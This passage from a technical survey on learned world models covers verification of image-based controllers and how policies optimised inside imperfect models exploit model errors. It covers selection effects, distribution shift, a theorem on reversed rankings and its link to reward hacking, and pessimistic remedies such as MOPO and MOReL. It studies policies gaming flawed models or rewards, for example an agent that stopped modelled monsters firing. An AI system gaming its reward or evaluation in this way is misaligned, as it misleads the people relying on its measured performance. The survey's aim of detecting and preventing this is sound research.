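| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 enemies | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
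| Doom, 14 enemies | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 20 enemies | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The Doom predictions were close to the measured values, even with more enemies than in training. In the grid world, every prediction was too optimistic, by a factor of about 2 in the best case and more than 20 in the others. Delgrange and colleagues call these predictions consistent with observation because they lie between the measured value and the share of successful episodes. But that share isn't discounted, so it isn't the quantity the model predicts.

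The estimated transition losses were 0.32 to 0.48 in Doom and 0.48 to 0.78 in the grid, which is consistent with the better predictions in Doom. Both ranges are too high to give a usable bound. With γ = 0.99, dividing even the lowest loss, 0.32, by 1−γ gives 32, which must still be multiplied by the length of an episode.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Sometimes engineers know how a vehicle moves but have no model of what its camera will see. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a light aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second. The aircraft's state consists of its distance from the centreline and its heading error, and simple equations give the next state for any steering angle. A neural network estimates the state from wing camera images, and a fixed formula turns the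 estimates into a steering angle.

The researchers trained a *generative adversarial network* on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. A generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images. The generator's input was the aircraft's state plus two extra numbers for everything else that varies between images, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. Joining the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, few enough for existing verification tools to handle.

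The proof divides the possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. The equations of motion then give all the cells that the aircraft could enter next. From these transitions, Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

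Several simplifications made this feasible. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), by Cai, Fan and Bak, notes that the original images were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels, while the steering network used greyscale images of 8 by 16. Katz and colleagues also replaced their first generator with a simpler network trained to imitate it. They restricted the two extra inputs to the range from −0.8 to 0.8, because values near the limits of −1 and 1 often produced images with visible faults.

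Cai, Fan and Bak added a harder test, in which a car must brake for a stationary obstacle. This test is the main benchmark in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which replaces the adversarial generator with a model whose extra inputs are physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range. A proof then covers a set of conditions that people can understand, whereas a range of −0.8 to 0.8 for an unnamed input has no clear meaning. The new model has about 29,000 parameters for colour images, compared with 3.86 million in the generator it replaces.

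The table shows the results for 10,000 combinations of distance and speed.

| Image generator | Verified by | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Adversarial, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Physical conditions, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

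Most of the unsafe cells are unsafe because of the car's braking limit, not the controller. At its maximum deceleration of 7.9 metres per second squared, the car needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. About 31% of all the combinations therefore lead to a collision whatever the controller does.

The largest improvement came from calculating both forwards and backwards. Boxes of reachable states grow at each step, so Akinwande and colleagues carry them forward only part of the way. They then calculate backwards from the collision to find every state that could lead to it. If the two sets don't overlap, the car is safe. This settled 3,774 of the greyscale cells. In the colour test, the computer had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells.

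A proof can be complete even when the generator it relies on is poor. Only the greyscale generator has an answer for every cell, but it scored 0.449 for structural similarity on images it had not seen, where 1 means identical images. It reproduced the scene's average brightness but lost its structure. The colour generator scored 0.823.

The need to verify a controller also affects its design. For the colour test, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the network that estimates distances from images with a smaller one, because the original's attention layers are hard to analyse. In about ten processor hours, the tool verified 120 cells with the replacement and 10 with a network of the original type and size. But the replacement's average error was 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the larger network.

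### Images outside the generator's range

A proof over generated images doesn't cover real images that the generator can't produce. Katz and colleagues took their training images from a single 200-metre stretch of one runway and leave other weather and times of day to future work. The proof places no limit on the steering network's output if a puddle reflects the sky or another aircraft stands on the centreline. The racing car that crashed near reflective surfaces had the same gap in its sensor model.

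Katz and colleagues measured the generator's coverage by searching for the generated image closest to each training image. This *recall* test exposed a serious fault in one candidate generator, which had learned to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes. However, the test used the training images, so it can't detect conditions missing from them.

A close match isn't enough either, because a small change in an image can cause a large change in steering. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work that found sequences of small image disturbances that could steer the aircraft off the runway. A proof could cover every image within a certain distance of a generated one, which they name as future work. Engineers could then count how many new camera images fall within that distance and use the count to bound the share that falls outside it.

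Even if only a small share of real images fall outside the proof, many runs can include at least one. The taxiing controller updates its steering once a second, so it uses 16 images in a 16-second run. If 1% of real images were outside the proof, independently of one another, about 15% of runs would include at least one. For the braking controller, which uses 238 images in 12 seconds, it would be about 91%. Not every such image leads to a crash, but the proof can't rule one out. In practice the images aren't independent, since a wet runway affects every image in a run. The uncovered images may therefore be concentrated in fewer runs that are almost entirely outside the proof.

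Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested the generator only on simulated images, so its accuracy on a real camera is unmeasured.

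## What goes wrong when the policy is optimised against the model?

The proofs for the taxiing aircraft and the braking car assumed a fixed controller. But engineers often train the policy inside the learned model, where the training algorithm searches for a policy that scores well. A high score can come from good behaviour or from an error in the model, and the algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

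Two mechanisms produce this model exploitation. *Selection* favours policies whose value the model happens to overestimate, even if the model is right on average. Under *distribution shift*, the policy reaches states for which the model had little training data.

### Selection

Suppose engineers compare 1,000 candidate policies for the warehouse robot, each of which actually fails in 2% of episodes. The model's predicted failure rate for each policy has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The engineers choose the policy with the lowest predicted rate. The lowest of 1,000 such errors is on average about 3.2 standard deviations below zero, or about 1 percentage point, so the model predicts that the chosen policy will fail in only about 1% of episodes.

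| Candidates compared | Average error for the best-looking policy | Its predicted failure rate | Its real failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 1.5% | 2% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.0% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.8% | 2% |

In practice the errors aren't independent. Two policies that drive in nearly the same way get nearly the same error, so 1,000 similar policies produce a smaller overstatement than the table shows. But training adjusts the policy's parameters step by step towards a higher predicted value, which can find a favourable error that no random list of 1,000 policies would contain.

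Selection can still improve the policy when the candidates differ in quality. Suppose the real failure rates also vary around 2%, with the same standard deviation of 0.3 points. Half of the winner's apparent advantage is then real. On average, it appears to fail in about 0.6% of episodes and really fails in 1.3%. The winner is better than the typical candidate, but it misses the 1% specification while appearing to meet it comfortably.

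The effect of optimisation depends on how the model's errors vary between policies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which concerns scores that stand in for a true reward, points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change their ranking. Choosing the highest score then does no harm, however many options there are. Similarly, if a model understated every failure rate by one percentage point, the engineers would still choose the right policy, but their guarantee would be false.

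Rare, large errors are much more dangerous. Suppose one policy in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the model, so that its predicted failure rate is zero but it actually fails in 10% of episodes, and no other policy has a predicted rate of zero. A search over 100 random candidates has about a 10% chance of including such a policy, and selects it if it does. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost 100%, so searching harder makes the outcome worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same pattern for proxy goals generally. If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, stronger optimisation continues to help. As extreme errors become more common, it stops helping and eventually does harm.

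Selection also affects confidence levels. If engineers calculate a separate 95% bound for each of 1,000 policies, about 50 of the bounds may be false, and a search for the lowest bound tends to pick one of them. A uniform bound avoids this problem because it covers whichever policy the search selects.

### Distribution shift

Selection would occur even if all the candidates visited the same states. Distribution shift needs only one policy, provided that it goes somewhere new.

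Suppose the model has a total variation error of 0.1 in one corner of the warehouse and is exact everywhere else. If 0.1% of the recorded steps come from that corner, the average error over the data is 0.0001. Over 100 steps, this adds about one percentage point to the bound on the failure probability. Now suppose training produces a policy that spends half its time in the corner. The average error on its path is 0.05, which is 500 times higher. Over 100 steps, this adds more than 99 percentage points to the bound, although the model hasn't changed.

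Training also tends to steer the policy towards places where the model is too optimistic. The policy loses some time by avoiding an aisle whose danger the model overstates, but training can lead it into an aisle whose danger the model understates. The errors along a trained policy's path can therefore be mostly optimistic, even if optimistic and pessimistic errors balance out across the warehouse.

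Collecting more data with the old policy is an inefficient remedy. The old policy would have to drive for 10 million steps to collect 10,000 steps in the corner, whereas the new one would need 20,000.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of data in *WoVR*. They trained *vision-language-action* policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements, inside a learned video model. The outside environment was LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. With a video model fitted to 1,500 recordings of the original policy, training raised the average success rate on two groups of tasks from 50.0% to 75.8%. The rate rose to 77.5% when they added 1,000 more recordings of the original policy, and to 82.5% when the extra 1,000 came from the partly trained policy instead.

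A follow-up paper, *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested its video model on the actions that a policy tries while exploring, and ran the same actions in a physics simulator to see what really happened. On a standard measure of the difference between predicted and actual images, the main camera's error was 0.206 for these actions and 0.148 for actions from recorded demonstrations. This is only weak evidence of shift, because the two tests used different scenes. Two rival models had lower errors on the exploring actions than on the demonstrations.

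The same problem affects learned models that predict text, such as the replies of a website or a software tool. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such models, describes "hallucination drift", in which the model's replies diverge from those of any real environment as an agent explores situations the model never saw in training.

### Reversed rankings

Both mechanisms depend on the model preferring one policy while the world favours another. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this into a definition. Let J_M(π) be the expected return of policy π in the model and J_W(π) its return in the world. The model and the world are *exploitable*, relative to a set of policies and a reward function, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

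J_M(π) > J_M(π′) and J_W(π′) > J_W(π).

The main theorem states that, with finitely many states and actions, any two non-trivial, non-equivalent models are exploitable on every policy set that contains an open subset. A model is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same return, and two models are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order.

An open subset contains some policy together with every policy close to it. The warehouse robot has 10 states and 4 actions, so a policy that chooses its actions at random has 30 adjustable probabilities, three per state, since the fourth is determined by the other three. The set must include every policy reached by small changes to these 30 numbers, in any combination. A short list of trained policies doesn't meet this condition, nor does a family of policies controlled by a single parameter.

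The theorem is not circular, because two rankings can differ without reversing any pair if one ties policies that the other separates. A simplified model could rate two policies as equal when one performs better in the world, yet never rank a worse policy above a better one. The theorem rules this out for flexible policies. Unless the model is trivial, losing even one distinction between policies implies that it reverses the order of some pair.

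The proof compares the *gradients* of the two returns, which give the direction of steepest improvement at each policy. Suppose two adjustments to the robot's policy have these effects per unit of change:

| Adjustment | Change in return in the model | Change in return in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Drive forward more often | +3 | +2 |
| Wait more often at crossings | +1 | +1 |
| One unit more driving, 2.5 units less waiting | +0.5 | −0.5 |

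The model correctly predicts that both adjustments help, but not their relative importance. The combination in the last row therefore improves the return in the model and reduces it in the world. Small steps in that direction and in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. Such a combination exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions.

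The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way at every policy in the open set. The return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so its values in a small region determine it everywhere. The paper uses this to extend the agreement from the open set to all policies. The return in the world must then be an increasing function of the return in the model, so the two rankings are identical, which contradicts the assumption that the models aren't equivalent.

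The paper proves that the result still holds when only good policies are considered, meaning the set of all policies whose return is within a small distance of the best. It proves the same for policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state.

### How this differs from reward hacking

The definition adapts an earlier one for *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well on a flawed reward function and badly on the intended one. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues proved that any two non-trivial, non-equivalent reward functions are hackable on policy sets that contain an open subset. They found an exception for finite policy sets, where every reward function has another that ties some policies the first ranks differently, but never reverses the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small missing condition to this result.

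Learned models have no such general guarantee on finite sets of policies. The paper gives a counterexample with two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, another never earns it, and the third earns it in only one of the two states. The policies rank in the same order whatever the transition probabilities are, so no simplified model can keep some distinctions between them and lose others. This example is harmless because no model can reverse the order. It shows that the proof for rewards doesn't carry over to models, but it doesn't show that exploitation is common on finite sets. The paper leaves open which finite sets allow a safe simplification.

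The difference arises because rewards can take any values and the return is linear in them, so designers can adjust them freely. Transition probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the return is nonlinear in them.

### The safe horizon

A reversal matters little if the two policies are almost equally good. The paper therefore also defines a stricter version, in which the model prefers one policy by more than ε and the world prefers the other by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the total variation distance is at most δ for every state and action, no such reversal exists as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

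H(ε, δ) = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

This *safe horizon* follows from the tight simulation lemma, which limits the difference between a policy's return in the model and its return in the world to some amount B. If one of two policies has the higher return by more than ε in the model, and the other has the higher return by more than ε in the world, the two gaps add up to more than 2ε. Their sum is at most 2B, because it consists of one model error for each policy. Such a reversal is therefore impossible when B is at most ε.

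With δ = 0.001 and ε = 1, the formula gives a safe horizon of about 32.6 steps. A simpler sufficient condition is that the effective horizon is below √(ε/δ), which is 31.6 here. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, so reversals larger than 1 are possible. The exact formula rules out only reversals above 9.0, out of a maximum return of 100, and the square-root rule only those above 10. To exclude reversals larger than 1 at this horizon, the engineers would have to reduce δ to about 0.0001.

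They could also plan over a shorter horizon, but this changes the task. An effective horizon of 32.6 corresponds to a γ of about 0.97, so a collision 100 steps ahead has 4% of its full weight, compared with 37% when γ is 0.99. The policy may then be safe from large reversals but fail to avoid dangers further away.

The formula is exact for the worst case. In the paper's example, one action is safe and the other has a probability δ at each step of leading to a state with no further reward. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the policy of always taking the risky action is worth 100 in the model but about 91 in the world, and the values are reversed for the policy of always taking the safe one.

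Other models can have far smaller reversals. The paper reports the largest reversal for several pairs of three-state models, using γ = 0.9 and policies controlled by a single number. One pair had a distance of 0.81 but a largest reversal of only 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. A second pair was closer, at 0.64, but had a reversal of 4.35. A third pair, with a distance of 0.14, had no reversal. The size of a model's error is therefore a poor guide to how misleading that model is.

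### From a reversal to a bad policy

A reversed pair also has no effect unless training moves from the better policy to the worse one. In the table of adjustments, training follows the model's gradient, adding 3 units of driving for every unit of waiting. This raises the return in the world by 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, so training improves the policy's real performance at this point, even though there is a harmful direction nearby. A small step along the model's gradient does harm only when that gradient points more than 90 degrees away from the gradient of the return in the world.

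The shortcut through the warehouse could produce such a conflict. Suppose an episode through the main aisles delivers 10 parcels and one through the shortcut delivers 12. As before, the model misses the shortcut's 10% risk of a collision, and each collision costs 50 parcels in lost work. If the policy takes the shortcut in a share p of episodes, its average return is

10 + 2p in the model, and 10 − 3p in the world.

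As training raises p from 0 to 1, the predicted return rises from 10 to 12 and the real return falls from 10 to 7.

Both situations can occur in the same training run. Early on, the policy still makes obvious mistakes, and correcting them helps both in the model and in the world. Once these improvements run out, more of the remaining gains in the model may come from the model's errors, so the real return can rise at first and then fall. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that optimising an imperfect reward score can also lead to steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery.

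A safety guarantee depends more on how accurately the model estimates failure rates than on how it ranks policies, since a model can rank every policy correctly and still understate every failure rate. If the model reverses the order of two policies that both fail in less than 1% of episodes, both still meet the specification. A uniform bound limits both kinds of error.

### Experiments with trained policies

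In an early example from 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a video game. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the modelled monsters from firing. When trained in the version of the model with the least randomness, it survived for about 2,100 steps in the model but only about 190 in the actual game, roughly as long as an agent that moved at random. The following year, Janner and colleagues introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the model by running the model for only short stretches from recorded states.

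Policies trained in modern video models can exploit them in a similar way. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a robot arm had to push a cube. After the first round of training in the model, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube, because the model didn't represent the spatial details of this movement accurately enough. On recorded test data, however, the same kind of model correctly predicted the outcome of 84% of cube-pushing attempts. The researchers then added recordings of the trained policy, refitted the model and trained the policy again from its starting point, which produced more precise movements.

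Jiang and colleagues tracked the policy's success rate during training, both in their video model and in the LIBERO simulator. Before they updated the model, the success rate in it could keep rising while the rate in the simulator lagged behind. The two rates moved closer together after the update. In one example, the model generated a successful grasp from actions that failed when the robot executed them, and rewarding such a grasp teaches the policy to repeat the failed actions.

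Training data can explain part of this optimism. Demonstrations collected to teach robots by imitation consist mostly of successes, so a model trained on them has few examples of failure to learn from. *World-VLA-Loop* therefore adds attempts that nearly succeeded to the training data. Without these attempts, the model correctly predicted 54% of outcomes on real-robot data, down from 90%.

Optimistic errors can also be largest for weak policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested video models on action sequences from four policies in simulated two-armed tasks. A line fitted to the baseline model's results implies that a policy with a real success rate of 10% would appear to succeed in about 18% of attempts, and one with a real rate of 90% in about 91%. The baseline generated successful completions after failed grasps. Further training on what happens after alternative actions reduced the average error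 in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. These errors were measured for fixed policies, and training a policy against the model could amplify them.

Some models underestimate policies instead. A comparison model in *PrimeSim* (2026) understated the success rates of the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. Such an error can hide a real improvement, but it doesn't make a poor policy look good.

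*PrimeSim*'s own model gave much better results. It ranked eight fixed policies in the same order as the LIBERO simulator, with an average error of 2.8 points. The researchers then trained a policy for 200 steps entirely inside the model. Its success rate rose by about the same amount in the model and in the simulator, so there was no sign of exploitation on average. But they deliberately kept the training short and haven't tested whether a policy trained this way also improves on a physical robot.

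The table compares policies' success rates before and after training in a model. For *World-VLA-Loop*, the third figure is the rate after the researchers refitted the model and trained the policy again.

| Work and task | Success in the model | Success outside the model | Outside environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PrimeSim*, 10 manipulation tasks | 60.1% → 71.9% | 61.7% → 73.2% | Physics simulator |
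| Jiang and colleagues, 40 manipulation tasks | Rises ahead of the outside rate before the update | 40.5% → 69.5% | Physics simulator |
| *World-VLA-Loop*, placing a cup | Rises during training | 13.3% → 36.7% → 50.0% | Physical robot |
| *World-VLA-Loop*, pushing a cube | Rises during training | 26.7% → 40.0% → 53.3% | Physical robot |

Training against the model did not lower any of these success rates in physical tests. Even the policy that moved in front of the cube succeeded more often than before training. Exploitation reduced the benefit of training but did not eliminate it. The size of this reduction is uncertain because each physical test consisted of only 30 attempts. The second round of training added four successes per task, which could be partly due to chance.

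Training in an imperfect model can also make better use of scarce real data. Jiang and colleagues gave each method 2,500 recorded attempts per group of tasks. Using them for ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 44.6%, while training in the video model reached 69.5%. On a physical Franka robot arm, their method raised the average rate over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%.

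*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trained policies in seven learned models, on two simulated tasks and with three kinds of reward. Every combination improved on the starting policy, but policies trained directly in the simulator still performed better. The paper reports the best score each policy reached during training, so its results don't show whether performance later declined.

Evidence from latent models is more limited. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a method that uses a latent model to improve its planned actions before each step. On one task, swinging a two-link pendulum upright, the predicted and actual returns differed little over 30 test episodes. The researchers suggest that the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step prevent errors from accumulating, but note that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

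Language agents can perform better after training in a learned environment than in the real one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a language model to generate an agent's tool responses. Agents trained with simulated search results scored 50.3% on search tasks, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine. The researchers could make the simulated results deliberately misleading, which exposed weaknesses that real searches rarely reveal. The benefit shrank when the simulating model received too little detail about the starting situation.

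These results measure average success, whereas the warehouse robot's specification concerns rare failures. A policy could raise its success rate by ten percentage points while adding a collision in one episode out of a hundred, and 30 test runs would miss that collision about 74% of the time. Accurate predictions of success rates for fixed policies don't rule out rare failures either. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between success rates in their model and on a physical robot, but they tested only six combinations of task and policy. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends also testing learned models under heavy optimisation, to see whether a policy can exploit visual errors, impossible contacts or loopholes in the reward. A model that fails this test may still be useful for ranking policies over short horizons, but the survey describes it as unsafe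 for training policies without supervision.

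## Which methods keep the guarantee valid when the policy is optimised against the model?

A policy search can break a guarantee because it tends to pick policies that do better in the model than in the real environment. Engineers can prevent this by bounding the model's error for every policy before the search, or by measuring the error again for the chosen policy afterwards. Where neither is practical, other methods limit which policies the search can choose or supervise the policy while it runs.

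### Uniform bounds and fresh data

The uniform bound from the warehouse robot's table of frequencies holds for whichever policy a search selects. Zhu and colleagues prove that this remains true when each question depends on earlier answers, and that the chance that the bound is false stays at α however many comparisons follow. An error of 0.001 requires 300 million samples. The bound also assumes a fixed environment, so it no longer applies if the warehouse changes its forklift routes.

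Collecting fresh data usually takes less effort when there are few policies to check. The engineers finish training, freeze the policy and run it for n new episodes. They set the safety margin to the largest distance they observe between the model's predicted path and the real one. The chance that this margin covers less than 95% of future episodes is at most 0.95^n, which falls below 5% at n = 59.

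If the margin is too wide, the engineers will probably retrain the policy and check it again. After 100 checks at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one margin is false can exceed 99%. To keep that chance at or below α, they can allow an error probability of α/(k(k+1)) in round k. The shares 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so this limit holds for any number of rounds. The table shows the result for α = 5%.

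| Round | Permitted chance of a false margin | New episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 72 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 94 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 151 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 239 |

Later rounds need only a few times as many episodes as the first, because the number of episodes grows logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. All 100 rounds take about 20,000 episodes in total. Engineers who commit to exactly 100 rounds in advance can give each round an equal share of the permitted error, 0.05%, which takes 149 episodes per round, or 14,900 in all.

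A uniform bound needs fewer samples than fresh tests when the environment is small and there are many decisions. In Zhu and colleagues' test with 200 comparisons, the model had only eight rows. Each fresh test could use only 1/200 of the permitted error, so it took 1,752 samples, more than the uniform bound needed for all 200 comparisons.

Collecting fresh data also requires running the new policy in the warehouse before anyone has shown that it is safe, which is the risk the model was supposed to remove.

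### Penalising uncertain predictions

Pessimism avoids these trial runs by lowering a policy's predicted value wherever the model may be wrong. Its best-known forms come from *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed set of records. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ converts it into units of reward. The simulation lemma, with the model and the world swapped, shows that λ = γ/(1−γ) is large enough when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and u measures total variation distance. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99.

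If u is at least as large as the true error for every state and action, no policy's penalised return exceeds its real return. Searching for the highest penalised return is then safe because it raises a lower bound on real return. In the warehouse, the shortcut's error bound of 0.61 would mean a penalty of about 60 on a step whose reward is at most 1.

Yu and colleagues also bound how much return this caution can lose. The trained policy's real return is at least J(π) − 2λE(π) for every other policy π, where E(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's path in the model. If u is 0.0001 on every step of the policy that gathered the data, E is 0.01 for that policy. The trained policy can then be worse than the data-gathering policy by at most about 2 out of 100.

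Both results fail if u underestimates the error. In the experiments, u was the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicted for the next state and reward. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune λ. Networks trained only on night-shift data can share the same mistake about the shortcut, and u is then close to zero there. The shortcut's true error of 0.1 should lead to a penalty of 9.9, but the penalty is almost zero, so the search can exploit the shortcut. A slippery floor, by contrast, is penalised even where the model predicts the slipping exactly.

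*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard boundary instead of a gradual penalty. A state-action pair is *known* if engineers can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most δ, and *unknown* otherwise. In the modified model, every unknown pair leads to HALT, a state that the policy can never leave and that gives the lowest possible reward at each step. A policy's return in this model can exceed its real return by at most the simulation lemma's bound for an error of δ, plus a term for errors in the starting state.

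To bound the failure probability, engineers can count HALT as a collision. The coupling argument then gives

P_real(failure) ≤ P_model(failure or HALT) + nδ.

A real run that leaves the known pairs does not weaken this bound further, because the matching run in the model already counts as a failure.

The practical version of MOReL has the same weakness as MOPO. Kidambi and colleagues treat a pair as known when the predictions of four networks differ by less than a tuned threshold, but this test doesn't guarantee any value of δ. Even with a perfect detector, the learned policy may do worse than the best policy, which may have to pass through places that the records don't cover. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method limited to the same records can avoid this loss.

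The 2020 experiments used D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOPO beat the same algorithm without a penalty on 11 of 12 datasets. The exception was a dataset that mixed expert and weaker runs of the one-legged Hopper. On it, MOPO scored 23.7, the version without the penalty scored 56.0, MOReL scored 108.7, and imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9. In separate tests, Kidambi and colleagues found that policies trained without pessimism could quickly lose real performance after a few hundred updates on three of four robots, whereas performance rose almost steadily with MOReL.

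Both approaches remain in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes uncertainty penalties, typically based on disagreement within an ensemble, as common in offline training with learned models. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends modelled runs in an absorbing state when predictions become unreliable, as MOReL does. Its absorbing state has a reward of zero, which is the worst case only if no reward is negative.

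Disagreement within an ensemble can still badly underestimate the model's error, as Singh's tests showed. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the records contain it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replaces the explicit penalty with a Bayesian approach. Bayesian methods average over plausible models, so they don't in general give a lower bound on real performance.

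### Staying close to a trusted policy

If the new policy behaves almost like the old one, data from the old policy still cover most of what the new one will encounter. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) uses this idea for *safe policy improvement*, which requires that each new policy not do substantially worse than its predecessor. In every state, the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking an action to the old policy's must stay between 2−C and C, and the new policy may not take any action the old one never takes.

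The main theorem requires C to be below 1/γ. Over t steps, a path can become up to C^t times as likely as before, while discounting multiplies its weight by γ^t. The product (γC)^t shrinks only if γC is below 1. With γ = 0.99, C must stay below about 1.01. A policy that takes the shortcut 1% of the time can raise that to at most about 1.01% in one update, and needs at least 390 updates to reach 50%.

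Let L_R and L_P be the model's average errors in the reward and the next latent state, both measured on the old policy's data. Let D be the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities. The theorem states that the real improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus

ζ = T (L_R/γ + K L_P) (1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1−γ)),

where T is the average episode length and K limits how sharply the modelled value can change between nearby states. The model must also be smooth, so that nearby states don't move apart by a factor of 1/γ or more per step. No part of ζ requires data from the new policy, so the engineers can calculate it before deploying the update.

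The allowance is very large, however. With γ = 0.99, D = 1.005 and episodes of 100 steps, the formula multiplies the average errors by about 30,000, so a reward error of 0.0001 alone would add about 3 units of return to the allowance. Delgrange and colleagues give a version with a confidence level for latent models with discrete states. With the same figures and rewards of at most 1, its proof requires more than 500 trillion recorded steps to estimate ζ to within one unit of return at 95% confidence.

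The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction. DeepSPI also subtracts the model's errors from the quantity that PPO maximises. This discourages encoder changes that would push the policy too far from its predecessor.

Delgrange and colleagues first tested DeepSPI in a small maze, with updates restricted as the theorem requires. The agent enters one of two corridors at random. Moving up earns a large bonus at the end of one corridor and a much larger penalty at the end of the other. PPO's encoder gave both end cells the same code, so the best available policy was never to move up, which earned a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI's encoder kept the cells distinct, and the resulting policy earned about 8.

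DeepSPI scored higher than PPO on 41 of 61 Atari games, although each run took about 62 minutes instead of 17. These runs used γ = 0.99, for which the theorem limits ratios to 1.01. The clipping range of 0.1 discourages only ratios above 1.1, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to these scores.

In both experiments the policy learned from steps in the game itself, and the model was used only to improve the encoder. A variant called DreamSPI trained the policy on imagined steps, where it can exploit the model. DreamSPI learned coherent behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than PPO's. The evidence that staying close to the old policy works well is therefore weakest for policies trained inside a model.

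### Accepting only changes that exceed the error

When a policy chosen using a model performs badly, engineers have to decide whether to improve the model or the decision rule that uses it. Zhu and colleagues prove that watching the system run isn't always enough to decide.

Suppose the robot meets a locked gate and can wait, go left or go right. Its decision rule only compares waiting with going left, and its model predicts that neither detour works, so it waits every time. If going left would work, a robot with a correct model would go left. If only going right would work, correcting the model would change nothing, because the rule leaves out that option. The robot never tries a detour, so its records are the same in both cases and match the model perfectly. Any estimate from these records of how much of the loss is due to the rule can be wrong by at least half of the total loss.

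Trying the left detour a few times would distinguish the two cases. Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of small environments that differed only in one untried action. Deliberately trying that action raised the accuracy of the diagnosis from 50% to 100%.

Their method, Dual-Frontier, doesn't try to assign blame. It compares each proposed change with the current policy and accepts the change only if

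S − B − ξ > 0.

S is the gain the model predicts, B bounds the model's error in this comparison, and ξ accounts for the error in estimating S from a limited number of simulated runs.

Suppose the model predicts that a change will lower the warehouse robot's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, so S is 0.5 percentage points. Each predicted rate can be wrong by up to nδ, so over 100 steps B is 200δ. With δ = 0.00002, B is 0.4 points, and the change passes if ξ is below 0.1 points. With δ = 0.00005, B is 1 point and the change is rejected, but it may not be harmful, so the engineers should collect more data before deciding.

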